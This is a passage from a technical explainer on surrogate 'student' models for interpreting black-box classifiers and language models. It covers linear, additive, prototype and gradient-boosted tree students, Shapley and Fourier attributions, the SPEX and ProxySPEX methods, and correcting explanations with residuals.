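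The pruned leaves described the forest's behaviour on inputs unlike any in the training data, such as many masked copies, so Shapley values computed on a pruned tree could be wrong. As a compromise, Vidal and Ferry mention running the exact method only on a limited region. A user could choose a region around the input being explained and get a smaller tree that matches the forest exactly on every input inside it.

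### Linear and additive students

An additive student replaces the fixed weights of a linear student with curves:

$$g(x) = b + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_n(x_n)$$

A person can plot each curve and see, for example, that risk rises steeply with age after 60. Neither form can represent an interaction, such as the way "not" changes the meaning of "bad".

Sometimes the weights are right even though the student is a poor copy. Take the sentiment teacher's outputs for "not bad" (0.7), "not" (0.4), "bad" (0.1) and the empty review (0.5). The linear student with the smallest squared error on these four inputs is

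$$g = 0.325 + 0.25\,[\text{not}] - 0.05\,[\text{bad}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. Every output is wrong by 0.175, and the R squared is only 0.35. But the weights, 0.25 and −0.05, are exactly the teacher's Shapley values.

This works because each word is present in half of the inputs, whether or not the other word is there. When the inputs vary independently, the best linear weight for input *j* is

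$$\beta_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

For a yes-or-no input, the weight equals the teacher's average output with the input present minus its average output with the input absent. It is therefore a correct average effect even when the teacher is highly non-linear. With more than two inputs, the weight generally differs from the Shapley value, which weights combinations of inputs differently. When inputs are correlated, as in most real data, the weight for one input can include the effect of another.

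### Invented patients

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, created 20,000 artificial patients by drawing values for 20 risk factors, each independently of the others to avoid correlated inputs. They described each patient in words and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They collected ten answers per patient from each model and fitted a linear regression to them.

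The students explained between 68% and 88% of the variation in the answers. Overfitting can hardly have inflated these figures, because the students had about 20 weights and were fitted to 200,000 answers. Having diabetes raised GPT-4's estimate by 14.6 percentage points on average, Claude's by 8.3 and Gemini's by 4.9.

Some of the other contrasts matter less than they seem to. The weight for waist-hip ratio was 0.43 for GPT-4 and 3.95 for Claude, a ninefold difference that Han and colleagues present as a difference in the models' knowledge. But these weights are for a change of 1 in the ratio, and most people's ratios lie between about 0.7 and 1.1. A realistic difference of 0.1 changes GPT-4's estimate by 0.04 percentage points and Claude's by 0.4, so the ratio has little effect on either model's estimate.

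The students are much less reliable for individual patients. For a healthy, non-smoking woman of 45 with a blood pressure of 120 over 80 and ordinary blood tests, the GPT-4 student's weights give a risk of about −7%. GPT-4 would presumably never give a negative risk, so anyone who used this student to explain her result would be explaining an answer that GPT-4 did not give.

The result is clearer for kidney function, which doctors estimate from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A 2009 equation also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, a practice that medical societies have since rejected. Han and colleagues fitted a student with the same form as this equation to each model's estimates for 20,000 invented patients. The fitted factor for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. If GPT-4 estimated a White patient's kidney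 function at 52, its student would predict about 60 for an otherwise identical Black patient. Kidney disease is commonly diagnosed below 60, so the higher estimate could delay treatment.

Race was independent of the other inputs, so correlations with them cannot explain this result, though they might explain the linear model of COMPAS. The factor is only an average, so GPT-4 might have applied something close to the old correction to every patient, or a larger one to some patients and none to others. Comparing its answers for pairs of patients who differ only in race would show which it did, without using a student.

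Han and colleagues also tested the heart-risk students on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The GPT-4 student ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard clinical formula, with a concordance of 0.736 against 0.727, where 0.5 is chance. Predicting real outcomes well is weak evidence of fidelity, though they argue that a student which predicted badly would have failed as an approximation. They also see it as an advantage that the students' estimates vary smoothly, while the language models' estimates cluster around certain values. Smooth estimates make a better risk calculator, but an explanation of the language models should also cover the clustering.

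### Comparing a score with real outcomes

An engineer who cannot query the teacher may still have a table of its past outputs. Distill-and-Compare, a method that Tan, Caruana and colleagues published in 2018, uses such a table to fit an additive model to a black-box risk score. It fits a second additive model to the real outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. If the two models' curves for age differ, the score may not reflect how age relates to real risk. Tan and colleagues applied the method to lending and criminal justice data.

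The comparison can mislead when the table lacks an input that the score uses. Suppose that *x* is the number of previous arrests and *u* is some measure of unemployment that the table omits. Let the score be *ax* + *bu* and the average real risk be *a*′*x* + *b*′*u*, and suppose that *u* rises by *c* on average for each extra arrest. The models can only use *x*, so their slopes are *a* + *bc* and *a*′ + *b*′*c*. The difference is

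$$(a - a') + (b - b')\,c$$

With *a* = *a*′ = 1, *b* = 2, *b*′ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4, the slopes are 1.8 and 1.2. The whole difference comes from unemployment, so the score appears to exaggerate the importance of arrests even though it weights them exactly right.

Tan and colleagues designed a statistical test for missing inputs. It indicated that the data ProPublica published on COMPAS probably lacked at least one input that COMPAS uses. In any student of COMPAS trained on that data, including an additive one, the missing input's effect may wrongly appear as an effect of the other inputs.

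### A linear student for every medical code

Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained linear students on 47,724 real hospital discharge summaries with 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. Each code had its own student, which predicted the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that code from the words in the summary, ignoring their order. Each student has about 50,000 weights, though the training penalised large weights to push many of them towards zero. A person can look up the most heavily weighted words for one code, but the whole collection has up to 446 million weights.

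The teachers DR-CAML and HAN covered all the codes, while TransICD covered only the 50 most common. Each cell in the table shows first how well the student matches its teacher, then how well a similar linear model trained on the true codes matches that teacher.

| Teacher | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation | F1, codes weighted equally | F1, all decisions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.794 / 0.036 | 0.498 / −0.195 | 0.052 / 0.012 | 0.416 / 0.353 |
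| HAN | 0.736 / 0.204 | 0.519 / 0.036 | 0.014 / 0.017 | 0.454 / 0.511 |
| TransICD | 0.838 / 0.587 | 0.539 / 0.662 | 0.507 / 0.476 | 0.592 / 0.580 |

Every student had a far higher rank correlation with its teacher than the model trained on the true codes did. But that model matched HAN better than HAN's student did on both F1 scores, and matched TransICD better than TransICD's student did on ordinary correlation.

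DR-CAML's scores of 0.794 and 0.052 can differ this much because a student can rank notes well and still assign too few codes. For example, a teacher might give a rare code a probability of 0.6 on ten notes and almost zero on the rest, while the student gives those ten notes 0.4. The student ranks the notes correctly but never crosses the threshold of 0.5, so its F1 score for that code is zero. With equal weighting, each of the thousands of rare codes counts as much as a common one. The student is therefore better suited to showing which notes raise the teacher's probability than to explaining why the teacher assigned a code.

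The figure of 0.036 also makes the student look better than it should. Averaged over codes, the comparison model ranked a note that had a code above one that lacked it only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The DR-CAML student did so 90% of the time, although it was trained without the true codes. A linear model can evidently do much better on this task, and a stronger comparison model would probably also have correlated better with DR-CAML.

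Wood-Doughty and colleagues explained a prediction by finding the four consecutive words with the highest average weight and adding five words on either side. Because each word's weight is fixed, "pneumonia" counts the same in "severe pneumonia" as in "no sign of pneumonia".

Wood-Doughty and colleagues evaluated the resulting passages with a classifier instead of a clinician. They trained it on a clinician's ratings, from an earlier study, of passages chosen by other models, to predict which passages the clinician would have called informative. It was right 67.2% of the time, compared with about 55% for always guessing "not informative." It labeled 52 of the student's 99 passages informative and 48 of DR-CAML's, but the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

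The classifier's scores can be odd. For a note coded for kidney stones, the student selected a list of other conditions, including asthma, osteoporosis and anxiety. The classifier scored this passage 0.46, just above the 0.45 cut-off for an informative explanation. Even a perfect classifier would only have measured whether the passage made sense to a clinician, not whether the teacher relied on it.

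### Prototype students

Lists of word weights are a poor match for how people discuss a text. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, present ProtoSurE, a student that explains a language model's classifications by whole sentences. It splits a text into sentences and uses an existing text encoder to turn each one into a vector *h*. It then compares each vector with a set of learned vectors *p*, called prototypes, and the score for class *c* is essentially

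$$s_c = \sum_i \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\cos(h_i, p_k)$$

where *i* runs over the sentences and *k* over the prototypes. The user sees each prototype as the training sentence closest to it. In one example, a hotel review praises the spotless room, the staff and the breakfast. The first sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, which has a weight of 0.95 for positive reviews, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. The sentences about staff and breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45.

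The student can learn from a small number of the teacher's labels. With Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, a student trained on 128 hotel reviews agreed with it 96.5% of the time, and 1,024 reviews raised agreement to 98.4%. Across three teachers and four data sets, agreement averaged 89%, ranging from 70.2% to 98.6%. Hotel reviews are easy to classify, and the encoder already captures much of their meaning, so some of the agreement on them probably comes from both models classifying them correctly.

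ProtoSurE also uses attributions computed on the teacher to steer the student toward the words that influenced the teacher most. Computing them offsets part of the saving that a student is meant to provide, and the method Wei and colleagues used for open models requires access to the teacher's internals. The benefit was small, with average agreement for Llama-3.1-8B rising from 91.1% to 91.9%, so an engineer could probably leave the attributions out.

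The number of prototypes determines how readable the student is. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000, and the explanations generally became more faithful as the number grew. But every sentence has some similarity to every prototype, so with 1,000 prototypes, a three-sentence review has 3,000 contributions to its score. The hotel example shows only the largest one for each sentence. Training also moves the prototypes away from their starting points, so the sentence the user sees only approximates the vector the student uses.

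Wei and colleagues tested the explanations on the teacher itself, which is better evidence than agreement on labels. They removed the sentences that the student ranked highest and measured how far the teacher's probability fell. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 0.156, compared with 0.118 for the best of four standard attribution methods. ProtoSurE caused the largest drop in all twelve combinations of teacher and data set. The standard methods score individual words, and Wei and colleagues added up those scores to rank sentences, which may have put the standard methods at a disadvantage.

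On GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, ProtoSurE again beat the alternatives, but removing the sentences it ranked highest from hotel reviews lowered the probability by only 0.005. Hotel reviews often repeat an opinion in several sentences, so the remaining ones may have been enough for the model. Even so, such a small drop is very weak evidence that the student had found the sentences GPT-4o-mini relied on.

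## Tree-based students and the attributions computed from them

A student model does not have to be readable if an engineer can calculate its attributions exactly and with little compute. A thousand decision trees are too many to read, but a short calculation at each leaf gives the Shapley values of the whole collection. A similar calculation gives the effects of combinations of words.

### Gradient-boosted trees

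Gradient boosting starts with a constant, the teacher's average output, and then fits each new tree *h* to the errors that remain:

$$g_k(x) = g_{k-1}(x) + \eta\,h_k(x), \qquad h_k \text{ fitted to } f(x) - g_{k-1}(x)$$

The learning rate η, often 0.1 or less, limits how much each tree corrects the student's error. Suppose the student's output for some input is 4 too high, η is 0.1, and every new tree predicts the remaining error perfectly. The first tree leaves an error of 3.6, and after 50 trees the error is about 0.02.

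The depth of the trees limits the interactions they can represent. If each tree has only one split, their sum is an additive student, which cannot represent interactions. Trees of depth three can represent interactions among up to three words.

### Shapley values from the leaves

Suppose an engineer trains the trees on masked copies of one text, so that each split tests whether a particular word is present. A copy reaches a given leaf only if it contains every word in some set *R* and no word in another set *L*. When a copy reaches the leaf, the leaf adds its value *c* to the student's output.

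To get Shapley values, add the words in random order. A word in *R* makes the copy reach the leaf if it enters after all the other words in *R* and before any word in *L*. A word in *L* makes the copy leave again if it is the first of *L* to enter and all of *R* is already there. With *r* words in *R* and *l* words in *L*, counting the orders gives the leaf's contribution to word *i*:

$$c\,\frac{(r-1)!\;l!}{(r+l)!} \ \text{ if } i \in R, \qquad -c\,\frac{r!\;(l-1)!}{(r+l)!} \ \text{ if } i \in L$$

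The Shapley value of a word is the sum of these contributions over all leaves of all trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* derives a more general formula that also covers interactions.

A sentiment model might give raw scores of −4 to "not good", 3 to "good" alone, −1 to "not" alone, and 0 to the input with both words masked. One tree with four leaves copies these scores exactly. The leaf for "not" alone contributes −0.5 to "not" and 0.5 to "good". The leaf for "good" alone contributes −1.5 to "not" and 1.5 to "good", and the leaf for both words contributes −2 to each. Adding these contributions gives Shapley values of −4 for "not" and 0 for "good".

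*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which works on ordinary tables, where each question in a tree compares a feature with a threshold. It goes down each tree and tracks what share of all possible feature subsets would reach each leaf, separately for each subset size because the Shapley formula weights the sizes differently. For *M* features, this replaces the factor of 2ᴹ in the running time of the general calculation with the square of the trees' depth. With 100 features and a depth of 10, a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ becomes a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a model with 1,000 trees of this size in 0.08 seconds.

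These values are exact only for a particular way of removing features. TreeSHAP supports two ways, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The interventional version fills in removed features from reference rows. The path-dependent version follows both branches at any split on a removed feature and averages the results, weighting each branch by its number of training examples.

The choice matters for a student trained on masked copies, because its tree already has a branch for a missing word and the correct calculation follows that branch. The path-dependent version instead averages over the word being present and absent. In the "not good" tree, with all four copies equally common in training, this averaging gives −2.75 for "not" and −0.75 for "good" instead of −4 and 0. The interventional version gives the correct values if its only reference row is the fully masked text.

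### Microsoft's mimic explainer

The Responsible AI dashboard in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning includes a global student of this type, called the Mimic Explainer. It trains LightGBM, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, to approximate the predictions of any model, and then runs TreeSHAP on the trees. It explains both single predictions and the model's overall behaviour.

The code comes from an open-source package whose documentation, Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.mimic package*, also calls the two models the teacher and the student. By default, the package oversamples the user's example rows to help the student fit the teacher. Oversampling is unlikely to help when two columns are always equal, because the trees can still split on either one.

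If the user supplies no rows to explain, the package takes overall feature importances from the student itself. By default, LightGBM counts how often the trees split on a feature, and another setting adds up how much those splits reduce the error. Lundberg and colleagues showed that either measure can fall when a model starts to rely more on a feature. In their example, a model outputs 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A second model adds 10 for every patient with a cough. With one patient for each combination of symptoms, the split on cough reduces the squared error by 3,200 in the first model but only 2,500 in the second, because the second tree splits on cough first. Supplying rows is therefore safer, because the package then aggregates the explanations of individual predictions.

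Another option is to scale the attributions using the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. This could hide a disagreement between the two models, so anyone who does it should compare the models' outputs separately.

### The Fourier transform of a value function

The zero for "good" is misleading because the word raises the score by 3 on its own and lowers it by 3 after "not", and these effects cancel in the average. A model that ignored "good" and gave 1.5 without "not" and −2.5 with it would have the same Shapley values.

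The Fourier transform keeps the missing information. It gives one coefficient to every set *T* of words:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S), \qquad f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

Here *f*(*S*) is the teacher's output when only the words in *S* remain. Each output counts as positive if *S* keeps an even number of the words in *T*, and as negative if it keeps an odd number. For "not good", with the outputs in the order neither word, "not", "good" and both, the coefficients are:

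| Set of words | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0 − 1 + 3 − 4) / 4 | −0.5 |
| "not" | (0 + 1 + 3 + 4) / 4 | 2 |
| "good" | (0 − 1 − 3 + 4) / 4 | 0 |
| "not" and "good" | (0 + 1 − 3 − 4) / 4 | −1.5 |

The coefficient of the empty set is the average output. A single word's average effect is −2 times its coefficient, so "not" lowers the score by 4 on average and "good" has no average effect. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives the change in one word's effect when the other is present. The coefficient for "not" and "good" is −1.5, so the presence of "not" changes the effect of "good" by −6, from 3 to −3.

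The squares of the coefficients add up to the average squared output, which is 6.5 here. Without the empty set's coefficient, they add up to the variance of the outputs, 6.25. "Not" alone accounts for 4 of the 6.25, or 64%, and the pair accounts for the other 36%. The best linear student would therefore have an R squared of 0.64, and it would predict that removing "good" from "not good" changes nothing, although removing it raises the teacher's score from −4 to −1.

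### From a small error to accurate coefficients

The same rule about squares applies to the residuals, the differences between the teacher's and student's outputs. If *G* stands for the student's coefficients, then

$$\sum_T \bigl(G(T) - F(T)\bigr)^2 = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S \bigl(g(S) - f(S)\bigr)^2$$

The right side is the student's mean squared error when every masked copy is equally likely. No term on the left can exceed the total, so no coefficient can be off by more than the square root of that error. If the mean squared error is 0.01, every coefficient is within 0.1 of the teacher's, and at most four can be off by 0.05 or more. Unlike the worst-case limit of 2*e* on Shapley values, this bound does not require knowing the student's largest error.

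Even with a good R squared of 0.9, a student can completely miss an interaction that accounts for up to 10% of the variance. If the variance is 6.25, a single coefficient can be off by up to 0.79. The error in the interaction's effect is larger, because the effect of *d* words together is 2ᵈ times the coefficient in size.

Shapley values follow from the coefficients too:

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

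Only the coefficients of sets with an odd number of words affect Shapley values, so the pair's coefficient does not change the values of "not" and "good". *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this fact. It fits boosted trees to outputs on masked inputs, searches the trees for important odd-sized sets, and estimates the Shapley values by regression on those sets.

*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves that a small enough squared error also guarantees accurate Shapley values. But for uniformly drawn masks, the error may have to be extremely small, because these masks nearly always keep about half the words. With 20 words, by the formula, a Shapley value can be off by up to 105 times the root-mean-square error. Real errors are unlikely to be this unfavourable, but masks spread evenly over the number of words kept are still a better test for Shapley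 values.

### Searching for interactions with SPEX

A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ Fourier coefficients, too many to calculate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that a few coefficients, mostly for small sets of words, usually determine a language model's output. The method chooses masks in a pattern that adds the coefficients together in groups. If a group has only one large coefficient, the method can identify its words by changing the masks in a planned way and recording when the group's total changes sign. The plan comes from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal.

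In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies the two words as a pair. Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to an altered version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction among those occurrences, "pulling" and "lever".

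*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the two explanations on GPT-4o mini itself. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is good evidence for the interaction, though it comes from a single question.

SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 parts. At 0.2 cents per query, one explanation would cost about 40 dollars.

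### How ProxySPEX works

*ProxySPEX* replaces the designed masks with random ones and uses boosted trees for the search. It trains a local student for each input in four steps.

First, it draws masks uniformly, so each word has a 50% chance of staying, and queries the teacher on each masked copy. The experiments used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks for an input with *n* parts, which is 4,096 to 16,384 queries for a 256-word review. It records a single number from each query, such as the raw score for a positive review. For a model that writes text, this number measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked input.

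Next, it fits the trees. The experimenters chose among 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees, and among maximum depths of three, five and unlimited, by testing each setting on masks not used for fitting.

The third step extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025) also uses this extraction algorithm to compute Shapley values. The algorithm works upwards from the leaves. At each question about whether a word is present, it combines the two branches' coefficients for each set of words. Half their sum is the new coefficient for that set, and half their difference, absent minus present, is the coefficient for the set with the word added.

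In the "not good" tree, the branch without "not" has the outputs 0 and 3. Their average is 1.5, and half their difference is −1.5. The branch with "not" has the outputs −1 and −4, with an average of −2.5 and a half-difference of 1.5. At the question about "not", taking the average and half-difference of the two averages gives −0.5 for the empty set and 2 for "not". Doing the same with the two half-differences gives 0 for "good" and −1.5 for the pair, as in the table. Coefficients from different trees add up.

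ProxySPEX then keeps only the largest coefficients. On both film reviews and captioned images, about 200 coefficients predicted the teacher's outputs as well as the full set. Because of the rule about squares, the squares of the dropped coefficients add up to exactly the mean squared difference between the full student and the shortened one. A tree of depth *d* can have up to 4ᵈ coefficients, so extracting them from deep trees is slow. ProxySHAP avoids this problem with a faster extraction method.

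The optional last step keeps the chosen sets of words but refits their coefficients to the teacher's recorded outputs by regression. ProxySPEX uses the refitted coefficients only if they better predict the teacher's outputs on held-out masks. The open-source library shapiq includes an implementation of ProxySPEX.

### Why trees find the interactions

Boosted trees grow one split at a time, so they find a large interaction most easily if some of its words also matter separately or in smaller groups. *ProxySPEX* calls this structure hierarchy and measures it with the direct subset rate. For each of the *k* largest coefficients, one removes each word in turn from its set and checks whether the smaller set's coefficient is also among the *k* largest. The rate is the share of checks that succeed, averaged over the *k* coefficients.

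The experimenters estimated the coefficients with SPEX, which does not assume a hierarchy, until R squared exceeded 0.9. On 20 samples from the film review and image captioning tasks, the rate stayed above 80% for every *k* they tried. This rate overstates how hierarchical the coefficients are, because the coefficient of a single word passes automatically whenever the empty set is on the list. For example, the three non-zero coefficients of "not good" have a rate of 83%, although "good" on its own has a coefficient of zero. The experiments also used DistilBERT and CLIP, which are small and do not write text.

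Hierarchy is likely to hold more widely because whenever a model needs several pieces of text together, the smaller sets of those pieces also have large coefficients. Suppose a model can answer a question only if three particular sentences all remain, so that its output is 1 when they do and 0 otherwise. Each of the eight sets formed from these sentences then has a coefficient of 1/8 or −1/8.

### Comparisons with SPEX and with linear students

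The main experiments covered four tasks.

| Task | Parts of each input | Inputs explained | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 256–512 words | 20 | DistilBERT |
| Questions about several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) | 64–128 sentences | 50 | Llama |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 256–512 words | 50 | Llama |
| Matching images with captions (MS-COCO) | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 | CLIP |

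The main text of *ProxySPEX* names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while its appendix names one with 3 billion, so it is unclear which model produced the results. Either would be a small teacher model by current standards.

On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same R squared on new masks. It was only about three times faster with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a slower teacher, queries would take up most of the time, and the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

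The experimenters also compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear student whose training sets many weights to zero. ProxySPEX's R squared was on average about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's, depending on the number of queries. The gap widened with more queries because LASSO stopped improving once it had learned each word's separate effect. SPEX did worse than LASSO with few queries.

R squared on random masks measures output fidelity, but here it also limits the errors in the explanation, because the explanation consists of Fourier coefficients. The experimenters also tested the explanations on the teacher by using each student to choose the parts whose removal should change the output most, then removing them. Removing the parts chosen with ProxySPEX changed the teacher's output over 20% more than removing those chosen with LASSO.

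ProxySPEX is still expensive for a single explanation. At 0.2 cents a call, 16,384 queries for one review cost about 33 dollars, compared with 2 dollars for LIME. The extra expense is probably worth it only if the user suspects that combinations of words matter.

### Training images and attention heads

The same procedure works on anything an experimenter can remove. In one case study, the removable parts were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the output was how strongly an image classifier preferred the correct answer on one test image. Each query required training a new classifier on part of the images. The experimenters reused 300,000 training runs from earlier research, each on a random half of the images, and fitted trees for 60 test images.

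Some of the interactions they found were among near-duplicates, which together contribute less than the sum of their separate contributions. Others were among images of different classes that seemed to help define a boundary together. The experimenters judged these groups by eye and did not retrain classifiers without them, so the results suggest effects of the training data but do not confirm them.

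In the second case study, which has a better test, the removable parts were attention heads, the units in a language model that pass information between tokens. The experimenters switched off random sets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They did this for 5,000 sets, which took about two and a half hours on one processor, and used the fitted student to decide which heads to keep.

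Butler and colleagues then tested the reduced models on the remaining 111 questions. In early, middle and late layers, the heads that ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy than both those that LASSO chose and the best of 5,000 random choices. They report that some reduced models did better than the complete one. Each question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. The coefficients also suggested that heads act mostly independently in early layers and interact more in later ones, mainly with other heads in the same layer.

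### Where the method fails

ProxySPEX does badly when a large interaction has no smaller ones beneath it. Boosted trees poorly fitted artificial functions built from ten random sets of five features, where no smaller set had an effect, because the first four splits on a set's features bring no gain. The single extracted trees had the same problem with a teacher whose output depended on whether exactly one of two features was positive. On artificial functions with a full hierarchy of interactions, boosted trees did much better than a linear model, a random forest or a neural network.

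Large interactions can be a problem even with a hierarchy. If an answer requires ten sentences at once, a random mask keeps all ten only once in 1,024 tries. Among 5,000 masked copies, only about five would produce the answer, which is very little to learn from. ProxySPEX and SPEX both assume that the important interactions are few and small, which may be wrong for a model that combines many pieces of evidence.

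The masks also determine which inputs the explanation describes. With a 256-word review, more than 99% of uniform masks keep between 104 and 152 words. The complete review is just one of 2²⁵⁶ equally likely copies, so a student can have an excellent R squared and still be wrong about the teacher's output on it, which is the output the user wants explained. It is therefore worth comparing the student and teacher on the complete review, then removing the words in the strongest interactions, separately and together, to see whether the teacher's output changes as the coefficients predict.

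*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises SPEX for being tested on only a handful of datasets and for finding combinations of words that researchers struggle to interpret. Both criticisms apply to ProxySPEX too, since few users will make sense of 200 coefficients. The paper also argues that SPEX does not lead to hypotheses about how to improve a model's reasoning. This seems too harsh, because the interaction in the trolley problem led directly to a rewording that almost eliminated the error.

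## Correcting an explanation for the student's errors

Subtracting the student's output from each recorded teacher output gives a residual, which measures the student's error on that input. Engineers can use these residuals to correct an explanation based on Shapley values.

The Shapley formula multiplies each output by a weight and adds up the results. The weights depend only on the number of parts, so they are the same for every model. Since the teacher *f* equals *g* + (*f* − *g*), its Shapley values split in the same way:

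$$\phi_i(f) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(f - g)$$

The first term is the student's Shapley value, which comes from its structure without any teacher calls. The second is the Shapley value of the residual, treated as if it were a model of its own. Here is an example with two features:

| | Teacher | Student | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the first only | 4 | 5 | −1 |
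| Output with the second only | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Output with both | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Shapley value of the first | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the second | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the teacher, the first feature adds 4 on its own and 8 after the second feature, for an average of 6. In the student, it adds 5 either way. In the residual, it adds −1 on its own and 3 after the second feature, for an average of 1. Adding the residual's averages to the student's gives the teacher's averages, which are 6 for the first feature and 4 for the second.

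### Which explanations allow this

The split works for any explanation that is a fixed weighted sum of outputs, such as leave-one-out scores, Fourier coefficients, interactions and Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values are like Shapley values, except that they give equal weight to every set of parts rather than to every set size. Gradients can be split too, but the correction then requires the teacher's gradients.

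LIME's coefficients qualify if the masks and closeness weights are fixed and every word stays in the model. Limiting the number of words disqualifies the coefficients, because the outputs then determine which words are kept.

Counterfactuals can't be corrected this way. The smallest edit that flips the teacher's decision isn't the sum of an edit for the student and an edit for the residual, and a residual has no decision to flip. Extracted trees and rankings can't be corrected this way either. Neither can absolute values, which matters because overall feature importance is often an average of absolute Shapley values. If the student's score is −1 and the residual's is 3, the teacher's score is 2, but the absolute values add up to 4. The engineer should correct each score before taking its absolute value.

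Both models' outputs must also be on the same scale. Residuals in probabilities can't correct Shapley values that a student computed for logits.

### Estimating the residual's share

The residual has 2ⁿ values, just like the teacher, so in practice the engineer estimates its Shapley values from a sample. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, call their method RegressionMSR. With *m* masked copies, the estimate is

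$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(g) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S} \bigl[f(S) - g(S)\bigr]\,\frac{a_i(S)}{D(S)}$$

Here *D*(*S*) is the probability of drawing the set *S*, and *a* is the weight of that set's output in the Shapley formula:

$$a_i(S) = \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!} \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad a_i(S) = -\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \ \text{ if } i \notin S$$

MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, because each teacher output contributes to every part's score. Without a student, one can apply the same formula directly to the teacher's outputs, but the estimates are noisy. The noise depends on the size of the outputs, so adding 100 to every output would make the estimates far noisier without changing the true Shapley values. With a student, the noise depends on the size of the residuals instead.

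In the two-feature example, suppose each draw picks one of the four copies at random. Every output is then multiplied by 2 or −2. For the first feature, the four possible estimates from the teacher's outputs are 0, 8, −4 and 20. They average 6, as they should, but their variance is 84. The corresponding estimates from the residuals are 0, −2, 2 and 4, which average 1 and have a variance of 5. Using the student therefore reduces the number of draws needed for a given accuracy by about 94%.

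Correcting with too few draws can make an explanation less accurate. Without correction, the student's score for the first feature is off by 1. With *m* independent draws, the corrected score has a typical error of √(5/*m*), which is below 1 only if *m* is more than 5. This threshold would be higher for a better student only if its bias shrank faster than the spread of its residuals.

Subtracting a simpler model is an older idea. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) uses a Taylor approximation of the model, whose Shapley values are easier to calculate. This can remove a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between the two models' estimates, so a correlation of 0.9 can remove 81%. RegressionMSR needs only the model's outputs, not the derivatives that a Taylor approximation requires.

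### Correcting on copies the student has not seen

The procedure that takes the least computation fits the student to all the teacher's recorded outputs and reuses them for the correction. But a student usually makes smaller errors on its training inputs than elsewhere. If a student had memorised its training copies, its residuals on them would be zero, so the correction would change nothing, however wrong the student was on other copies.

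Cross-fitting avoids this. Witter and colleagues split the copies into ten parts, train a student on nine of them and correct its Shapley values on the tenth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and average the ten results. Since no student was trained on the copies used to correct it, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the teacher's Shapley value. *X4Val* (2026) uses the same construction to evaluate policies and notes that, unlike with a single split, every labelled sample contributes a held-out residual.

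If the engineer never draws the same copy twice, the held-out copies exclude every copy the student trained on, so their residuals are too large to represent all copies. Witter and colleagues count the residuals on the training copies exactly and use the held-out ones only to estimate the residuals on the remaining copies.

For tree students, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and weighting, and reusing all the samples typically gave 1.8 times the error. Cross-fitting took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long. With a large language model as the teacher, the extra time would hardly matter, because fitting ten small students takes little time compared with calling the teacher.

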